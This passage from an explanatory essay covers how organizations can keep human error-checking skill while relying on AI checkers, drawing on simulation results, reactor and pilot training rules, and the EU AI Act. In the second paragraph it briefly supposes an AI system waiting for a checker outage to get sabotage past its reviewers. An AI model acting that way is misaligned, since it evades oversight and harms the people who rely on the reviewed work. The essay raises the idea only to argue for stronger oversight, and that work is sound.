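The strongest checker is still the best on average. Over a long simulated history that includes the interruptions, the organization using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organization with the weakest checker. During interruptions alone, the organization with the strongest checker does worse, missing 41.3% of errors compared with 23.0%. If those rates stayed the same, interruptions would have to take up about 40% of the time before the weakest checker came out ahead, and few companies would keep paying for a checker that was interrupted that often.

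But an average is reassuring only if errors don't cluster during the interruptions. A major software update might disable the checker and introduce new errors on the same day. An attacker, or an AI system trying to get sabotage past its reviewers, could also wait for the checker to fail. In the simulation, 78.5% of errors get through at that moment.

How much skill people should keep depends on how long the checker's outages last, as well as on its average availability. Suppose two checkers are each unavailable a fifth of the time, but one fails on scattered days and the other for months at a stretch. Training that starts after a failure comes too late for a one-day outage but can help a great deal in a long one. In the model, when outages are long, the first bit of skill is worth more than twice as much during an outage as while the checker is working. When outages are scattered at random,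 it is worth the same at both times.

### When the result fails

The mechanism depends on human skill becoming less useful as the checker improves, but some tools could make that skill more useful. For example, a better AI critic could make legal knowledge more useful. If it points to a line of payroll code and cites an overtime rule, people may need to know the law to judge the warning rather than just accept it.

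Very strict limits on false alarms can also reverse the effect. When the limit is below about 2.3%, a little evidence can achieve almost nothing alone but make further evidence more useful. With a 1% limit, this happens only where people and the checker together catch between about 4% and 28% of errors. The effect does not reverse under any limit if the checker, helped only by the basic checks, already catches at least half of the errors.

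The result also assumes that people contribute something while the checker works. If they matter only as a backup, a better checker doesn't by itself make their skill less valuable. The result may also be misleading if people and the checker tend to miss the same errors, because their evidence then can't simply be added together.

Finally, skill may not fade much, or a little training may maintain it. Studies of colonoscopy have produced conflicting results on whether experienced doctors lose skill after working with AI, and airline pilots seem to keep their handling skills better than their mental ones. The 15% loss per period could therefore be far too high for some tasks and too low for others.

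### Setting a minimum

An organization could require that people always be able to catch a certain share of errors without the checker, even if maintaining less of this ability would be cheaper. Gan and Gan estimated the cost of requiring at least 50% detection whenever the checker failed. With the two weaker checkers, the requirement added no cost because the organizations already met it. With the strongest, it raised the cost per period from 0.701 to 0.807, or about 15%.

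The middle checker costs 1.203 per period, so in this example an organization would do better to buy the strongest checker and also pay for the minimum. These figures come from the same simulation, but they suggest that an organization can use better AI and still maintain human skill.

Training takes time, so an organization has to keep more skill in reserve than the minimum it needs. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1 to meet its standard, loses 10% of its skill each period, and can't benefit from new training until four periods after the checker fails. If it starts at 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training helps. To stay at or above 1, it has to start at 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.372.

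Given the simulation's other assumptions, a team that had to keep catching 90% of errors until the new training took effect would need to start by catching about 96%. Staff turnover raises the requirement. If a tenth of the team also left each period and took an average share of the skill with them, the starting level would have to be about 1.88. It could be lower if trainees were already due to finish during the interruption, or if checking by hand kept people's skills up.

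Accepting more false alarms is a quicker way to catch more errors. In the organization with the strongest checker, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% raises detection at the start of an interruption from 21.5% to 50.6%. If 20 of 1,000 changes contain errors, reviewers would catch about ten errors instead of four, but they would hold up 196 good changes instead of 49. The extra delay is probably worth it for a week if the changes affect people's wages, but would be hard to keep up for a year.

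Stricter standards can require an unrealistic amount of skill. To catch 99% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate, the organization with the middle checker would need 6.3 times its current expertise. Gan and Gan think that safety plans for advanced AI, where even one successful attack may be too many, would have to rely more on a second checker, delays or suspending the service. A minimum level of detection protects people whenever an interruption begins, but an attacker can still try many times or choose a kind of error that nobody has tested for.

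### Testing whether the skill is there

An organization can estimate its reserve of unaided checking ability by testing reviewers, without an automated checker, on new cases with known answers. With 100 faulty cases and 100 good ones, the standard error of d′, a measure of how well reviewers tell faulty cases from good ones, is about 0.25. That is precise enough to distinguish a team that catches half of the errors from one that catches 90%, but not to detect the loss of skill over one period. Using 400 good cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16.

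Testing the checker alone and the reviewers with the checker can also reveal automation bias. If the reviewers' squared d′ is 2.71 without the checker and the checker's own is 6.25, their combined score should be 8.96. Reviewers who just accepted the checker's verdict would score 6.25. A score in between suggests either that they defer too much or that they and the checker miss the same errors. (If the checker reports only "pass" or "fail", some of its information is lost as well.)

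Repeated tests on current work can reveal that a checker has become worse, perhaps because the work has changed. These tests matter because the model's reserve calculation covers only failures that people recognize, and people won't start checking by hand if they don't know the checker has failed.

Testing reviewers is a better way to measure their ability to check work than counting them. At the machine learning conference ICLR, submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025, and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make decisions, rose by only 31.9%, so each handled an average of 14.1 submissions instead of 11.6. A conference could have plenty of reviewers and still have too few people able to resolve their disagreements.

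### What reactor operators and pilots have to practice

Regulators in nuclear power and aviation already require people to keep up skills that automation gives them little chance to use. In the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, *Subpart F* covers reactor operators, *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* covers airline pilots' recent experience, and *§ 121.423 Pilots* covers their simulator training for unusual situations.

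| | Reactor operators | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Recent practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days, in the aircraft type or an approved simulator |
| Unusual situations | Yearly practice of listed events, such as loss of coolant or electrical power | Manual slow flight, unreliable airspeed readings and recovery from upsets, every 24 months |
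| After a lapse in practice | 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant | Three supervised takeoffs and landings, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure |

Reactor operators also have to pass an operating test every year. They practice some other events every two years, including the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. This malfunction is the closest counterpart to an AI checker failing, and a plant can rehearse it on a simulator without endangering anyone.

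The amount of practice these rules require can be misleading. An operator may work seven quiet shifts without having to diagnose anything, which is why the yearly tests and rehearsals matter. The airline rule on recent experience doesn't state that the pilot must handle the controls during the three landings, whereas eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications*, which covers smaller commercial operators, requires the pilot in command to have been the "sole manipulator of the flight controls".

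In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. As Gan and Gan recount, government auditors found in 2016 that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so. A company that tells its programmers to check some payroll changes by hand, but doesn't record whether they do, would have the same problem.

A new, optional set of US reactor rules bases its requirements for operators on how much a plant depends on them. It took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that some plants can meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident. Operators at these plants don't need individual licenses. But eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training,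 examination, and proficiency programs* still requires the plants to retest their operators periodically and have a program to maintain their proficiency.

Plants that depend on human action face stricter rules under eCFR's *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program*. Their operators must take a full examination at least every 24 months, and anyone who fails must stop work until they have retrained and passed. To keep operators in practice, the company follows a program that it proposes and the regulator approves, rather than a fixed number of shifts.

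This seems a better model for AI than one rule for everyone. A company could keep less human skill if it showed that its system stayed safe without human help, and would have to keep more if its safety plan relied on people stepping in. But neither the nuclear nor the aviation rules specify what share of errors people should be able to catch, which a company would need to know to use Gan and Gan's method.

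### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some that affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Developers have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online copy of that part of the Act, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

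- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organization that uses the system to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The organization must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think that using it as instructed poses certain serious risks.

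These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as certain biometric systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

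Suppose a hospital uses AI to look for bleeding on brain scans and puts an experienced radiologist in charge of overseeing it. The radiologist is clearly competent at the start, but over the next three years they may never read a scan without seeing the AI's marks first. A stop button would be little help if nobody could read the scans without the AI. Neither article specifies how often the radiologist should practice without AI, when the hospital should test them again, or how much bleeding they should be able to find if the system goes down.

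A court or regulator could reasonably read "necessary competence" as a continuing requirement, which a hospital would break by keeping an overseer whose skills had faded. But without a test or a minimum standard, it would be hard to tell when that had happened. The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias doesn't solve this, because knowing about the bias doesn't teach anyone to find bleeding. Exercises that make people decide before they see the AI's answer might help with both the bias and the fading skills.

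The same 2026 regulation also weakened the Act's more general duty on "AI literacy". Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Even a strong literacy rule wouldn't have been enough here, because someone can understand how an AI system works and still be unable to do the same work without it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) suggests judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It distinguishes between taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and combining human and AI judgment to do better than either alone. A hospital could require different skills for each. A radiologist who takes over during an outage needs to read whole scans unaided, while one who reviews the AI's uncertain cases needs to be good at borderline ones.

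### Who should pay?

Employers have the strongest reason to pay for the skills their own work requires, because they decide how much to automate and they gain when work goes faster. If the payroll company expects programmers to be able to check holiday rules during an outage, it should give them paid time to practice. The nuclear and aviation rules mostly work this way. The plant or airline has to provide the training, and it may not assign the work to someone who hasn't kept in practice, nor may that person do it.

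An employer that decides for itself how much checking skill to keep will probably keep too little if other people suffer from its mistakes. Gan and Gan simulated an organization with a medium-strength checker that bore only 30% of the harm from missed errors. When the checker first failed, the organization caught 23% of errors, compared with 50% for one with the same checker that bore all the harm. Liability for mistakes would narrow this gap. But with the strongest checker, even an organization that bore all the harm caught only 21.5%, so a society that wants to guarantee a minimum level of skill has to require it directly.

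Developers should pay for what only they can provide. The payroll company can't easily find out whether an AI checker has changed since last month, or which kinds of code its developer never tested it on. The developer could announce changes to the checker, report outages honestly and supply test cases with known errors. It would be reasonable to hold the developer liable if a customer relied on the checker for work the developer had wrongly said it could handle. Otherwise, the customer would be paying for a reserve it had planned using false information.

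Individual users should only have to maintain skills that are easy to keep and protect them from serious harm. The parent in the overdose case can reasonably be expected to read the label and multiply 12 by 15, but not to learn pharmacology. The same goes for employees. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. A radiologist who has no time to practice and no authority to switch the system off shouldn't be blamed for its mistakes.

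A small bakery can't afford to keep up the skills of its own payroll expert. It could share one with other bakeries through a trade association, which would also give the expert more cases to learn from. But if all the bakeries use the same AI system and it fails, they will all need the expert in the same week. The association would have to plan for this, perhaps by agreeing in advance which bakeries could pay the same wages as last month and correct them later.
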